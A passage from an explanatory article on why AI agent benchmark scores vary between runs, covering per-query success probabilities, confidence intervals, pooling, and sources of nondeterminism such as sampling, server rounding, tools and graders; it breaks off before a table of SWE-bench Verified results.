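# Run-to-run variance in agent success rates and the skewed distribution of success across benchmark queries

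## What a benchmark score says about an agent that does not always succeed

An AI agent is a language model that carries out an instruction by repeatedly calling tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and reading the results until it finishes or hits a limit. Developers and researchers measure agents on benchmarks, which are collections of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether the agent succeeded. The published result is usually a single percentage. An agent that solves a task once may fail it on the next attempt, even with the same instructions and software, so the percentage depends partly on which attempts the tester happened to see.

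### Agents, queries, attempts and runs

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software that turns this text into actions. It gives the model tools, carries out its tool calls and sets limits such as a maximum number of steps. Many writers call it a "scaffold", and Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, note that the literature uses "scaffold", "harness" and even "agent" as synonyms. A benchmark always tests the model and the harness together, and *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, includes this point in its definitions.

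The same model's score can differ by several points between harnesses. On the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 has two entries from May 2026. It scored 83.4% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness, and 78.2% in Terminus 2, a harness from the benchmark's makers. Settings matter too. Hardy and colleagues count GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and at minimal reasoning effort as two different models. So a claim about how often "an agent" succeeds only makes sense for a specific combination of model, settings, harness and environment.

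A query is one item of a benchmark and consists of a task, a starting state and a rule for deciding success. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 coding queries, the task is to resolve an issue filed against a public software project, the starting state is the project's code, and the rule is a set of automated tests. In Anthropic's example of a flight-booking query, success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database at the end, not on whether the agent says it has booked the flight.

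A success rate depends on the benchmark's rules for what counts as success, and those rules can be wrong about what a person would want. On one airline query, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy and got the user a better result than the benchmark's designers had foreseen, but the benchmark recorded a failure.

An attempt is one try by the agent at one query, scored as success or failure. A run is one attempt at every query in the benchmark. Anthropic calls an attempt a "trial", others call it a "sample" or "rollout", and many papers call it a "run", so readers have to check whether "five runs" means five attempts at one query or five passes through the whole benchmark.

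### One attempt per query

Researchers usually let the agent try each query once and report the fraction it solved as pass@1. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) write in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that this is standard in research papers, model releases and public leaderboards. They point out that the name is misleading, because pass@1 is supposed to be the probability of solving a task in one attempt, and a single success or failure is very weak evidence about that probability.

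Agent benchmark scores are often reported without confidence intervals, largely because repeated runs are expensive. An attempt can involve a long chain of tool calls, a simulated environment and paid access to the model, and each repetition costs the same again. *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark in which agents curate scientific knowledge about fruit flies, lists SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld as influential benchmarks that reported scores without formal confidence intervals, and gives expense as the reason. Recent work with long tasks has the same problem. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports no error bars for its main experiments because each agent had one long attempt per task, though it repeated six of its benchmarks four times to get a rough idea of the spread.

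Some benchmark scores are based on repeated attempts at each task. The command for submitting results to the Terminal-Bench leaderboard specifies five attempts per task, and the leaderboard lists every score with an error margin. The original Terminal-Bench results averaged several runs for most agents, with one attempt per task in each run.

A single run can give a misleading picture of an agent. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran the same agents ten times, the gap between an agent's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Individual outcomes can also change when the overall score does not. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate software through its visual interface, ran one agent twice on 278 tasks. The pass rate was 52.5% both times, yet 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome, with about 24 going from success to failure and another 24 going the other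 way. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), whose tasks run across several business applications and earn partial credit, describes a task on which one model scored zero points in one attempt but got through the first application in another before it stalled.

### The success probability of a query

A better description gives each query a success probability, p, which is the chance that this agent succeeds at this query in one attempt. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat p as a fixed number that the tester doesn't know. The outcome can vary between attempts, but p stays the same. Another agent or grading rule will generally have a different p on the same task, so even a benchmark author who has a good idea of the task's difficulty can't determine p from that alone.

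A single attempt scores either 1 or 0, but the agent's probability of success, p, is often somewhere in between. Anthropic mentions an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. If a benchmark contained only those two tasks and attempts were independent, the agent's true average would be 70%, but a run that attempts each task once could only score 0%, 50% or 100%, with probabilities of 5%, 50% and 45%. The average score over many runs would approach 70%, because 0.05 × 0 + 0.50 × 50 + 0.45 × 100 = 70.

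A benchmark score is an average of estimates, one per query. With only one attempt per query, each estimate is very crude. If the tester makes more attempts, each query has an observed success rate (successes divided by attempts), and the score is the average of these rates.

The mean is the sum of the values divided by their count. The median is the middle value after sorting, or the point halfway between the two middle values when the count is even. Variance measures spread and is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the original values. For a single attempt, scored 1 or 0, the variance is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for the query with p = 50%, 0.09 for the one with p = 90%, and zero for a query on which the agent always succeeds or always fails.

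The standard error is the standard deviation an estimate would have across many repetitions of the whole measurement. In the two-query benchmark, the standard error of a single run is 29 percentage points, which makes the score nearly useless. Running each query twenty times reduces the standard error to 6.5 points.

### These queries, or queries like them

"Repeating the whole measurement" can mean running the agent again on the same queries or running it on new queries of the same kind. The scores will usually vary more in the second case, because the queries change as well as the agent's behavior from run to run.

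*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on a fixed benchmark and "generalized accuracy" as performance on all potential items similar to those in it. For an agent, the first corresponds to the fixed-benchmark target, its true average on exactly these queries, and the second to the task-population target, its true average on the wider kind of task from which the queries are sampled. Evaluators often use one percentage to estimate both, and NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, says that they may not make clear which one they mean. The uncertainty is larger for the task-population target, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy when the same data show no significant difference in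 generalized accuracy.

Each target has its uses. A developer who reruns an old set of tasks after every change to check that nothing has broken cares only about those tasks. A company choosing an agent for next year's support tickets wants to know how the agent will do on tickets like the fifty in the benchmark, not on those fifty, which are already closed.

More attempts are enough to estimate the first target but not the second. For example, Milletarì and Kundu describe a population in which 75% of tasks are hard for the agent, with p = 20%, and 25% are easy, with p = 80%. The agent's average over the population is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 80 = 35%. Suppose somebody builds a benchmark by drawing two queries at random from this population.

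| Queries drawn | Chance of this draw | Agent's true average on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Two hard | 56.25% | 20% |
| One hard, one easy | 37.5% | 50% |
| Two easy | 6.25% | 80% |

With a few thousand attempts at each query, the tester will know to within a point or so which row applies, but 35% is not in any of the rows. Any number of further attempts would only give a more exact value of 20, 50 or 80. To get near 35% reliably, the benchmark needs more queries.

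The gap is smaller but still present on a benchmark of realistic size. Milletarì and Kundu also simulated 20 queries, with success probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and 20 attempts at each query. The attempts alone contributed a standard error of about 2.0 percentage points, while the standard error for the average over the whole population of queries was about 7.3 points. They also deliberately made the mistake of treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks, which gave 2.5 points, roughly a third of the correct figure. The incorrect figure keeps shrinking as attempts are added, which makes the mistake tempting, but the correct one levels off because there are still only 20 queries.

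Even the larger figure depends on the assumption that the queries are independent random draws from the population of interest. Benchmark builders may have picked them by hand or written several variations on one theme, and more attempts at the same queries will not correct an unrepresentative mix. The population may also be narrower than a reader supposes. Hardy and colleagues caution that even if a result generalizes to new tasks of the same kind, this does not show that the benchmark represents real-world use.

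An error bar next to a score doesn't remove the ambiguity, because it may describe either the score's sensitivity to the choice of benchmark items or its variation across repeated runs. *FlyAOC* computes its intervals by repeatedly resampling its benchmark items, which are genes, and recalculating the score each time. It warns that these intervals show how sensitive the score is to the choice of genes and should not be read as the spread of repeated runs. A tester could measure that spread by repeating the runs on the same genes, and could report it with the same ± sign.

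### Ten queries, twenty attempts each

An invented example combines these difficulties. A benchmark category contains ten queries, and a tester runs one agent 20 times on each. The table lists the queries in order of success rate.

| Query | Successes in 20 attempts | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 5% |
| 6 | 1 | 5% |
| 7 | 2 | 10% |
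| 8 | 14 | 70% |
| 9 | 19 | 95% |
| 10 | 20 | 100% |

The tester knows each of these rates only roughly. Query 8 had a 70% success rate, but another 20 attempts could easily give 60% or 80%, and the four queries without a single success may include one that the agent would solve once in fifty tries. The typical success rate in this category is also unclear, since the mean of the ten rates is 28.5% and the median is 5%. If a second model scored a few points higher on the same ten queries, the tester would still have to find out whether it was better or just luckier.

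## Estimating the success rate of one query from many attempts

Query 5 in the ten-query example had one success in 20 attempts, so its observed success rate was 5%, but the agent's true success probability, p, could easily be 2% or 15%. A short calculation gives the plausible range if every attempt has the same p and the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the others.

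### The binomial model

Under those two conditions, the number of successes s in n attempts follows the binomial distribution:

P(s) = C(n, s) × p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s)

Here C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose which s of the n attempts succeed. With p = 5% and n = 20, the agent has a 36% chance of no successes, a 38% chance of one and a 19% chance of two. Seeing only failures on such a query is therefore fairly common.

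The standard error follows from the variance of a single attempt, p(1 − p). The variances of independent attempts add, so the number of successes in n attempts has variance np(1 − p). Dividing this number by n to get the observed rate divides the variance by n², giving p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that variance, √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Attempts | Standard error at p = 5% | At p = 50% | At p = 95% |
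|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8 points | 50.0 points | 21.8 points |
| 5 | 9.7 points | 22.4 points | 9.7 points |
| 20 | 4.9 points | 11.2 points | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 2.2 points | 5.0 points | 2.2 points |

Halving the error takes four times as many attempts. The error is smaller at success rates of 5% and 95%, but at 5% it is 4.9 points, about as large as the rate itself. Milletarì and Kundu point out that queries with identical success probabilities can also have different observed rates after a limited number of attempts, so a gap between two queries may be due entirely to chance.

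### Intervals near zero and one

The textbook 95% interval is the observed success rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the observed rate because the true rate is unknown. If an agent succeeds once in 20 attempts, the interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, even though a success rate can't be negative. If all 20 attempts fail, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the agent can never succeed. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar et al., 2025) mentions both faults in its argument against normal approximations for small samples.

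A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions of the experiment. With p = 5% and 20 attempts, the textbook interval contains it only 64% of the time, mainly because 36% of experiments end without a success. Bootstrapping, which resamples the observed attempts and recalculates the rate each time, doesn't help because resampling 20 failures always gives 20 failures. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated many interval methods on small evaluations and found bootstrap intervals overconfident in nearly all cases.

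For pass/fail scores on 15 to 100 items, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval. It also uses the normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error separately for each candidate value of p. The interval consists of every p that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. Writing r for the observed rate and z for 1.96, the two ends are:

[r + z²/(2n) ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

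For one success in 20 attempts, the interval is centered at 12.3% and extends 11.4 points in each direction, from 0.9% to 23.6%.

The Bayesian method starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which values of p are plausible before any attempts. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, a and b. After s successes and f failures, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + s, b + f) posterior, so a and b act like successes and failures from earlier attempts. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which treats all values of p as equally plausible. After one success and 19 failures, it becomes Beta(2, 20), which has a mean of 9.1% and puts 95% of its probability between 1.2% and 23.8%.

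| Method | 1 success in 20 | 0 successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook normal | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0% to 16.1% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 1.2% to 23.8% | 0.1% to 16.1% |

If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% Wilson intervals would contain the true p, whereas a 95% Beta interval contains p with 95% probability, given the prior. With 20 attempts and a uniform prior, the two intervals nearly coincide, and either is fine. With fewer attempts, the approximations become less accurate and the prior matters more. Arawjo's evalstats software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 observations, and many agent benchmarks have fewer attempts than that per query.

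### Zero successes

When every attempt fails, the upper limit on p is easy to calculate exactly. An agent fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 13.9% for n = 20. If p were any higher, 20 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. This limit is lower than the 16.1% in the table because it is one-sided, with the whole 5% chance of error on the upper side. Dividing 3 by n gives a quick approximation, here 15%.

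A query that the agent solves only once in fifty tries still has a 67% chance of showing no successes in 20 attempts.

Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran into this problem with a small coding agent that made eight attempts at each of 128 queries and never solved 83 of them. Nguyen cautions that "never" describes only those attempts, because a query that the agent solves one time in ten has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of going unsolved in eight attempts. Two modified versions of the agent then made eight further attempts between them at each of the 83 queries and solved seven, with 10 successes in 664 attempts. Nguyen doesn't credit the modifications, since the unmodified agent could have had the same few successes if its success rate on some of these queries was just above zero.

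Even the 13.9% limit needs care when a tester applies it to a whole list, because it describes one query chosen in advance. If an agent had p = 13.9% on every one of 100 queries, about five of them would still show no success in 20 attempts, and the tester would wrongly single out those five as hopeless.

The same calculation applies to queries with no failures. Query 10 had 20 successes in 20 attempts, so the one-sided lower limit for its p is 86.1%. An agent that mishandles one booking in eight could have that record. A tester who wants 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time needs 299 successes without a failure.

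### Learning from the other queries

A uniform prior pulls every estimate toward 50%. With one attempt, the posterior mean is 67% after a success and 33% after a failure. Hariri and colleagues prove that when agents make equal numbers of attempts at the same queries, ranking them by posterior mean gives the same order as ranking them by plain average. But 33% is implausibly high for an agent that has just failed a query in a category where it nearly always fails.

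Partial pooling replaces the uniform prior with one fitted to all the queries in the category. If the fitted prior is Beta(a, b), the estimate for a query with s successes in n attempts is (a + s)/(a + b + n), so the prior has the same weight as a + b attempts. When the queries have similar success rates, a + b is large and the estimates move far toward the category's mean.

The next table compares two such priors. The first, Beta(3, 7), might come from a category whose success probabilities cluster around 30%. The second is the Beta distribution that best fits the ten-query example, with a ≈ 0.15 and b ≈ 0.34.

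| Successes in 20 | Observed rate | Estimate with Beta(3, 7) | Estimate with the prior fitted to the ten queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 5% | 13.3% | 5.6% |
| 14 | 70% | 56.7% | 69.1% |
| 20 | 100% | 76.7% | 98.3% |

The fitted prior carries only as much weight as half an attempt because the ten queries' success rates differ so much. Most are near 0% and a few are near 100%, so an extreme result on another query would be unsurprising and need little correction. In the category where success rates are clustered, an extreme result would be unusual and probably due in large part to luck.

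Partial pooling therefore helps most when there are few attempts per query and the queries are alike, but it can mislead a tester who is looking for exceptions. If a broken tool makes one query in the clustered category impossible, the pooled estimate is still 10% after 20 failures, and the raw count of zero successes is a better warning. Pooled estimates also vary less from query to query than the true probabilities do, so a histogram of them makes extreme queries look rarer than they are. A prior fitted to only ten queries is also a rough estimate.

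Old results can also serve as a prior. Hariri and colleagues simulated eight models on 30 questions, changed each model slightly and used the original results as prior data for ranking the new versions. This improved the rankings when there were few new attempts. But when they included 16 old attempts per question, the rankings eventually became worse than with a uniform prior, because the old data still outweighed the new.

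Real evaluations often have more levels than queries and attempts. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a UK AI Security Institute framework for data in which attempts belong to queries, queries to subdomains and subdomains to domains. Their hierarchical models use the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value and always convert back to a probability between 0 and 1. In their first example, the log-odds of each domain come from a normal distribution whose mean and spread the model learns from the data. They recommend this approach especially for groups with fewer than about 20 data points, where t-tests become unreliable. They prefer mildly informative priors to a uniform prior, which they don't consider neutral because evaluators usually know something about how hard a benchmark is. They want these priors stated openly so that others can criticize them.

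The measured benefits so far are mixed. A follow-up presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared hierarchical models with a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. On an agentic benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap estimates. NIST found that models of this family estimated generalized accuracy about the same as simpler methods did and measured the uncertainty more efficiently, but required more assumptions.

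Two other studies found little or no clear gain from pooling. *HSPR* (2026), a method for recovering agents' scores on software benchmarks, had an average error of 1.66 percentage points with its hierarchy and 1.81 without it, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, fitted a Beta prior across 57 olympiad problems with 24 short attempts each, then forecast how many longer attempts would succeed. The prior alone reduced the average error from 5.94 to 5.92 solved attempts out of 171. Both studies measured errors in totals, where mistakes on individual queries can cancel, so they may understate the benefit of pooling for a single query.

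### When attempts are not independent

All of these formulas overstate the evidence if attempts influence one another or share a cause of failure. If every pair of attempts at a query has correlation c, the variance of the observed rate is 1 + (n − 1)c times the binomial value. With 20 attempts, even a correlation of 0.1 multiplies the variance by 2.9, so the 20 attempts provide only about as much information as seven independent ones.

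The most obvious danger is leftover state. If an agent books a flight in its first attempt and the reservation is still in the database during the second, the agent may find the work already done, or the booking system may refuse a duplicate. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) guard against this in Thinkingbox, their benchmark of 507 business tasks, by restoring the starting data and opening an isolated tool session for every attempt. They also do not let attempts at the same task share database rows, cached tool results or side effects. Hasan and colleagues give each attempt its own container (a sealed-off software environment) and a new model session.

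If the software caches the model's reply to a prompt and returns it whenever the same prompt comes up, twenty attempts may be twenty copies of a single attempt, and the observed rate can only be 0% or 100%. Many servers also cache the intermediate calculations for the beginning of a prompt, which saves time but still lets the model generate a new reply.

Providers can change a model without changing its name. Suppose an update raises the agent's chance of success on a query from 20% for the first ten attempts to 80% for the last ten. The observed rate will be around 50%, which is wrong for both versions. A tester who makes all the attempts at query 1 before moving on to query 2 may not notice, because the change looks like a difference between queries. It is safer to run the whole benchmark repeatedly and compare the early passes with the late ones.

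Rate limits, which cap the number of requests a customer can send per minute, can make attempts run out of time. If the time limit keeps running while the harness waits to send its next request, attempts made during a busy hour will tend to fail together. Some agents are much more likely to run out of time than others. In Nguyen's experiments, the time limit ended 12.6% of attempts by a larger model but only 0.3% of attempts by the small model, which usually stopped on its own long before the limit.

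An outage can interrupt many attempts at once. Nguyen's largest experiment had 4,620 planned attempts and broke down three times, once because the software had too many files open, once because an outside signal stopped it, and once because the model server ran out of memory. After each breakdown, Nguyen continued with the attempts that had not yet started, and later repeated the 24 interrupted attempts.

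Repeating a whole session is a good check for hidden causes that affect many of its attempts at once. Nguyen's unmodified small agent solved 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 in another on the same queries. Variation between attempts at each query would by itself give this difference a standard deviation of about seven, so a gap of six is unremarkable. One pair of sessions is only weak evidence against shared causes, though, because it would not reveal a modest effect.

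### Timeouts and crashes

An attempt that runs out of time or steps should count as a failure, because those limits are part of the harness. A crash that the agent causes, for example by filling the machine's memory, should count as a failure too. If the machine or network fails for unrelated reasons, the attempt gives no information about the agent, and the tester should repeat it. But if the measurement is supposed to include the reliability of the whole service, outages should also count as failures.

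Nguyen counts an attempt as unsolved if it reaches a limit or ends without a patch (the proposed change to the code), and repeats attempts that the infrastructure interrupted. Thinkingbox instead inspects the database when the attempt ends or reaches its maximum number of steps, so an agent that has made every required change can pass even if it is still talking to the customer at the step limit. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded score for programs that imitate a hidden game-playing program. A missing or invalid move gets the worst possible score for that move, so a crash can't improve the result.

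These choices can change a finding. In one of Nguyen's comparisons, removing the agent's earlier reasoning from its prompts made it much slower, and 11.5% of its attempts reached the five-minute limit unsolved, compared with 1.8% for the normal agent. The success rate fell by an estimated 2.1 percentage points when Nguyen counted timeouts as failures and by 1.3 points when he treated them as missing data. Neither drop was statistically significant. Excluding timeouts is too generous to the slower agent, because the prompt change caused the slowness.

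Testers should set the rule for excluding or repeating attempts before they see any results. In Nguyen's simulation, dropping the worst queries after looking at the outcomes raised the rate of false approvals of a useless change from at most 2% to between 32% and 41%. Selectively discarding failed attempts as "probably infrastructure" can cause the same problem, so a report should give the number of repeated or excluded attempts for each agent.

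### How many attempts are enough

The number of attempts per query varies widely in practice. Rahmani and colleagues ran most models once per target and one model five times. Hasan and colleagues made three attempts per problem in their longer conditions, and the Terminal-Bench leaderboard asks for five per task. Luettgau and colleagues had only ten repeats per task on GAIA, an agent benchmark, because of the cost. Li and colleagues made 20 attempts, and Hariri and colleagues, whose models only had to answer mathematics questions, made 80.

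| Attempts | Standard error at p = 50% | Upper limit for p after zero successes | Chance of zero successes if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28.9 points | 63.2% | 72.9% |
| 5 | 22.4 points | 45.1% | 59.0% |
| 8 | 17.7 points | 31.2% | 43.0% |
| 20 | 11.2 points | 13.9% | 12.2% |
| 64 | 6.3 points | 4.6% | 0.1% |

Three attempts are enough to tell a query that the agent nearly always solves from one that it nearly always fails. If the agent's success rate p on a query is 90%, it fails three times in a row in only one of a thousand experiments. Three attempts give very little information about success rates in between, and five are not much better. Eight failures in a row make p = 50% very unlikely but are quite consistent with p = 10%.

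If an agent solves a query one time in ten, twenty attempts will usually include at least one success, but twenty attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate near 50%. The 95% Wilson interval for 10 successes in 20 attempts runs from 30% to 70%, and even 32 successes in 64 leave a range of 38% to 62%. It takes about 385 attempts to estimate a rate near 50% to within five percentage points at the same confidence level. Few testers will pay for that many attempts on every query, and they seldom need to, because errors on separate queries partly cancel in the benchmark average. The extra attempts can be worth the money for a single query whose failures would be costly.

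## Why identical runs end differently and what a fixed seed controls

The binomial formulas apply regardless of why one attempt succeeds and the next fails, but a tester who wants to reduce the variation, or make it repeatable with a fixed seed, has to know where it comes from. Some comes from deliberate randomness in how a language model writes. The rest comes from the tools and machines the agent uses, simulated users, the grader, and rounding errors on the model's server.

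### Token sampling

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the logits into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, which the tester chooses. If the logits of the top two tokens differ by 1 and all other tokens have negligible probability, the top token has a probability of 73% at temperature 1.0, 88% at 0.5 and 99.3% at 0.2. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so "temperature 0" by convention means always taking the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

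At higher temperatures the software draws each token at random. A simple sampler lays the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, takes the next number from a pseudo-random generator and picks the token whose segment contains that number. The seed starts the generator, so the same seed gives the same sequence of numbers. An agent can make thousands of these draws in one attempt, and a single draw can determine which file it opens first.

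Changing the sampling seed moves the score a lot on a small benchmark. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran small models repeatedly on mathematics problems in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 52.3% on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points over ten seeds. On the 500 problems of MATH500, it averaged 94.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three seeds. They also describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 seeds, but the upper figure can't be right for independent attempts at 30 problems, where the true standard deviation is at most 9.1 points. The 15-point figure may be the gap between the best and worst seeds.

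### Rounding errors and server load

Computers round most fractions, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run models. Just above 1, the numbers BF16 can represent are about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that rounds up to 1.0078. But if 1 and 0.0016 are added first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds down to 1 again.

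Such errors change the logits slightly, which can change the chosen token when two are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked a different word.

The order of the additions changes because a server processes requests from several customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up the sums. Horace He and colleagues argued in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines' *Connectionism*, September 2025) that this is the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying answers. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, they point out that a pass through a model usually contains no additions whose order depends on which parallel calculation finishes first,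 which had been the usual explanation. The same batch would give the same result again, but customers can't control who else is using the server. In He's demonstration, which Chugh recounts in *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, 1,000 answers to one prompt agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued one way and eight another.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores by running four models at temperature 0 on every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. Across these 12 setups, the AIME'24 score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in BF16 and zero in FP32, a 32-bit format. So at temperature 0, changing the hardware and batch size moved the score at least as much as changing the sampling seed did in Hochlehnert's experiment. On MATH500, more than 90% of the model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared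 with 2.2% in FP32, but the standard deviation of the BF16 score was only 1.04 points.

The evidence that low precision adds variance is weaker when the model samples at a higher temperature. Yuan and colleagues argue that it still does, because the averages of 16 sampled runs on AIME'24 differed more between setups in BF16 than in FP32 for this model. With 64 runs, the order reversed. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6.3 points, averages of 16 runs will have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points from sampling alone, close to the observed 1.7 in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. Hochlehnert and colleagues found gaps of up to 8 points on AIME'24 when they ran the same model on five computer clusters, averaging over ten seeds on each. Chance explains much of this too, since it would typically leave four or five points between the best and worst of five such averages.

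Engineers can remove the dependence on batch size by making the server add numbers in a fixed order. Popular serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang have modes for this, but they don't always work. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four configurations of these modes by checking whether the logits matched to the last bit. With the model Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four passed every test. With Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some tests in every category, including tests in which the server reused its stored calculations for the beginning of a prompt. Agents depend heavily on this reuse because each request repeats the conversation so far. Qin and colleagues built a server that matched in all 5,488 comparisons.

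Speed has been the other obstacle. *CoRun* (2026) reports that the slower calculations cut a server's output by up to 74%, and *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that this slowdown may be why people use deterministic serving mostly for debugging. The slowdown is shrinking quickly. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) made the output independent of the batch at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing modes. A tester who reaches a model through a provider's API still has to use whatever setup the provider runs.

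### Tools, networks and timing

Even when the model's calculations are identical, the agent's tools may respond differently. A website may be slow or a download may fail, so the agent has to handle a situation that didn't arise in the previous run. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) simulated this by rejecting tool calls at random. Rejecting 10% of them noticeably lowered scores at every task length and difficulty, and rejecting 30% lowered them further.

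The harness can fail as well. In *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, between 2.5% and 5.5% of attempts in one experiment ended in errors such as a container taking too long to start. The rate was as high as 21.5% for agents from other developers, which the harness had to install inside each container. *InfraBench* (2026), in which agents repair broken computer systems, reruns attempts that fail during setup and doesn't score the failures. It scores everything that happens after setup, so an agent can't get another try by breaking its own network connection.

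When a task has a time limit, a small difference in speed, such as a delay from a busy model server, can decide whether a run succeeds. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that timeouts caused more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Allowing more time closed a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4, so the slower harness had trailed mostly because it ran out of time. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents eight hours for every task, and the strongest models now rarely or never time out.

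Memory limits also affect success rates. gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026) recounts that Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources and kept everything else the same. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones, under which 5.8% of attempts hit infrastructure errors. Most of this gap is a difference between two setups, not variation between identical runs, because a memory limit is a fixed setting. But a strict limit may also make identical runs end differently, because it leaves no room for brief peaks in memory use, which can come at different moments in different attempts.

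Runs months apart can differ because the outside world has changed, which making more attempts in the same week wouldn't reveal. Buchanan and colleagues identified 28 queries in Terminal-Bench 2.0 that needed repair, and 43% of these had problems with software packages, web services or websites that had changed since the benchmark's release.

### Simulated users and graders

Customer-service benchmarks often use a second language model to play the customer. In *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), the agent must ask this simulated customer for the details it needs, and one failure category covers attempts in which the agent never obtained a decisive detail. The customer's replies can vary between attempts, so the customer may volunteer a detail in one attempt and mention it only when asked in another. Fixing the agent's seed doesn't remove this variation, because the customer model has a separate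 seed. A scripted customer would remove it but couldn't answer questions the script's author didn't foresee.

Graders can also be inconsistent. Automated tests are sometimes "flaky", meaning they pass the same work at one time and fail it at another. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench fixed 19 queries because of flakiness or unclear requirements. *SaaS-Bench* uses a language model to judge open-ended work, such as the quality of a report, which adds another source of variation.

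Speed is hard to grade because measured times fluctuate. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) counts an attempt as a success if the agent's system responds faster than a deliberately slowed version. It averages three measurements of each system and uses the same recorded baseline for all agents. Requiring an improvement of at least 10% lowered the success rate from 44.0% to 39.9%. So about one success in eleven was an improvement of less than 10%, and noise could most easily produce or hide improvements that small.

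A tester can measure the grader's share of the variation by saving the final state of each attempt and grading it several times. This costs much less than running the agent again, but it won't expose a grader that makes the same mistake every time. The grader for one Terminal-Bench query required the agent to leave a database file unchanged to the last byte. The instructions didn't mention this requirement, so an agent could follow them and still fail every attempt.

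### Ten runs on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the combined effect of these sources, apart from simulated users, on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of 500 queries. They tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B trained further for agentic coding) and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two harnesses, the researchers' own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, at its suggested temperature and at temperature 0. They ran the full benchmark ten times in each of these 12 configurations, for a total of 60,000 attempts, 1.88 million tool calls and more than 25 billion tokens.

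The table gives the average score and the standard deviation between runs.

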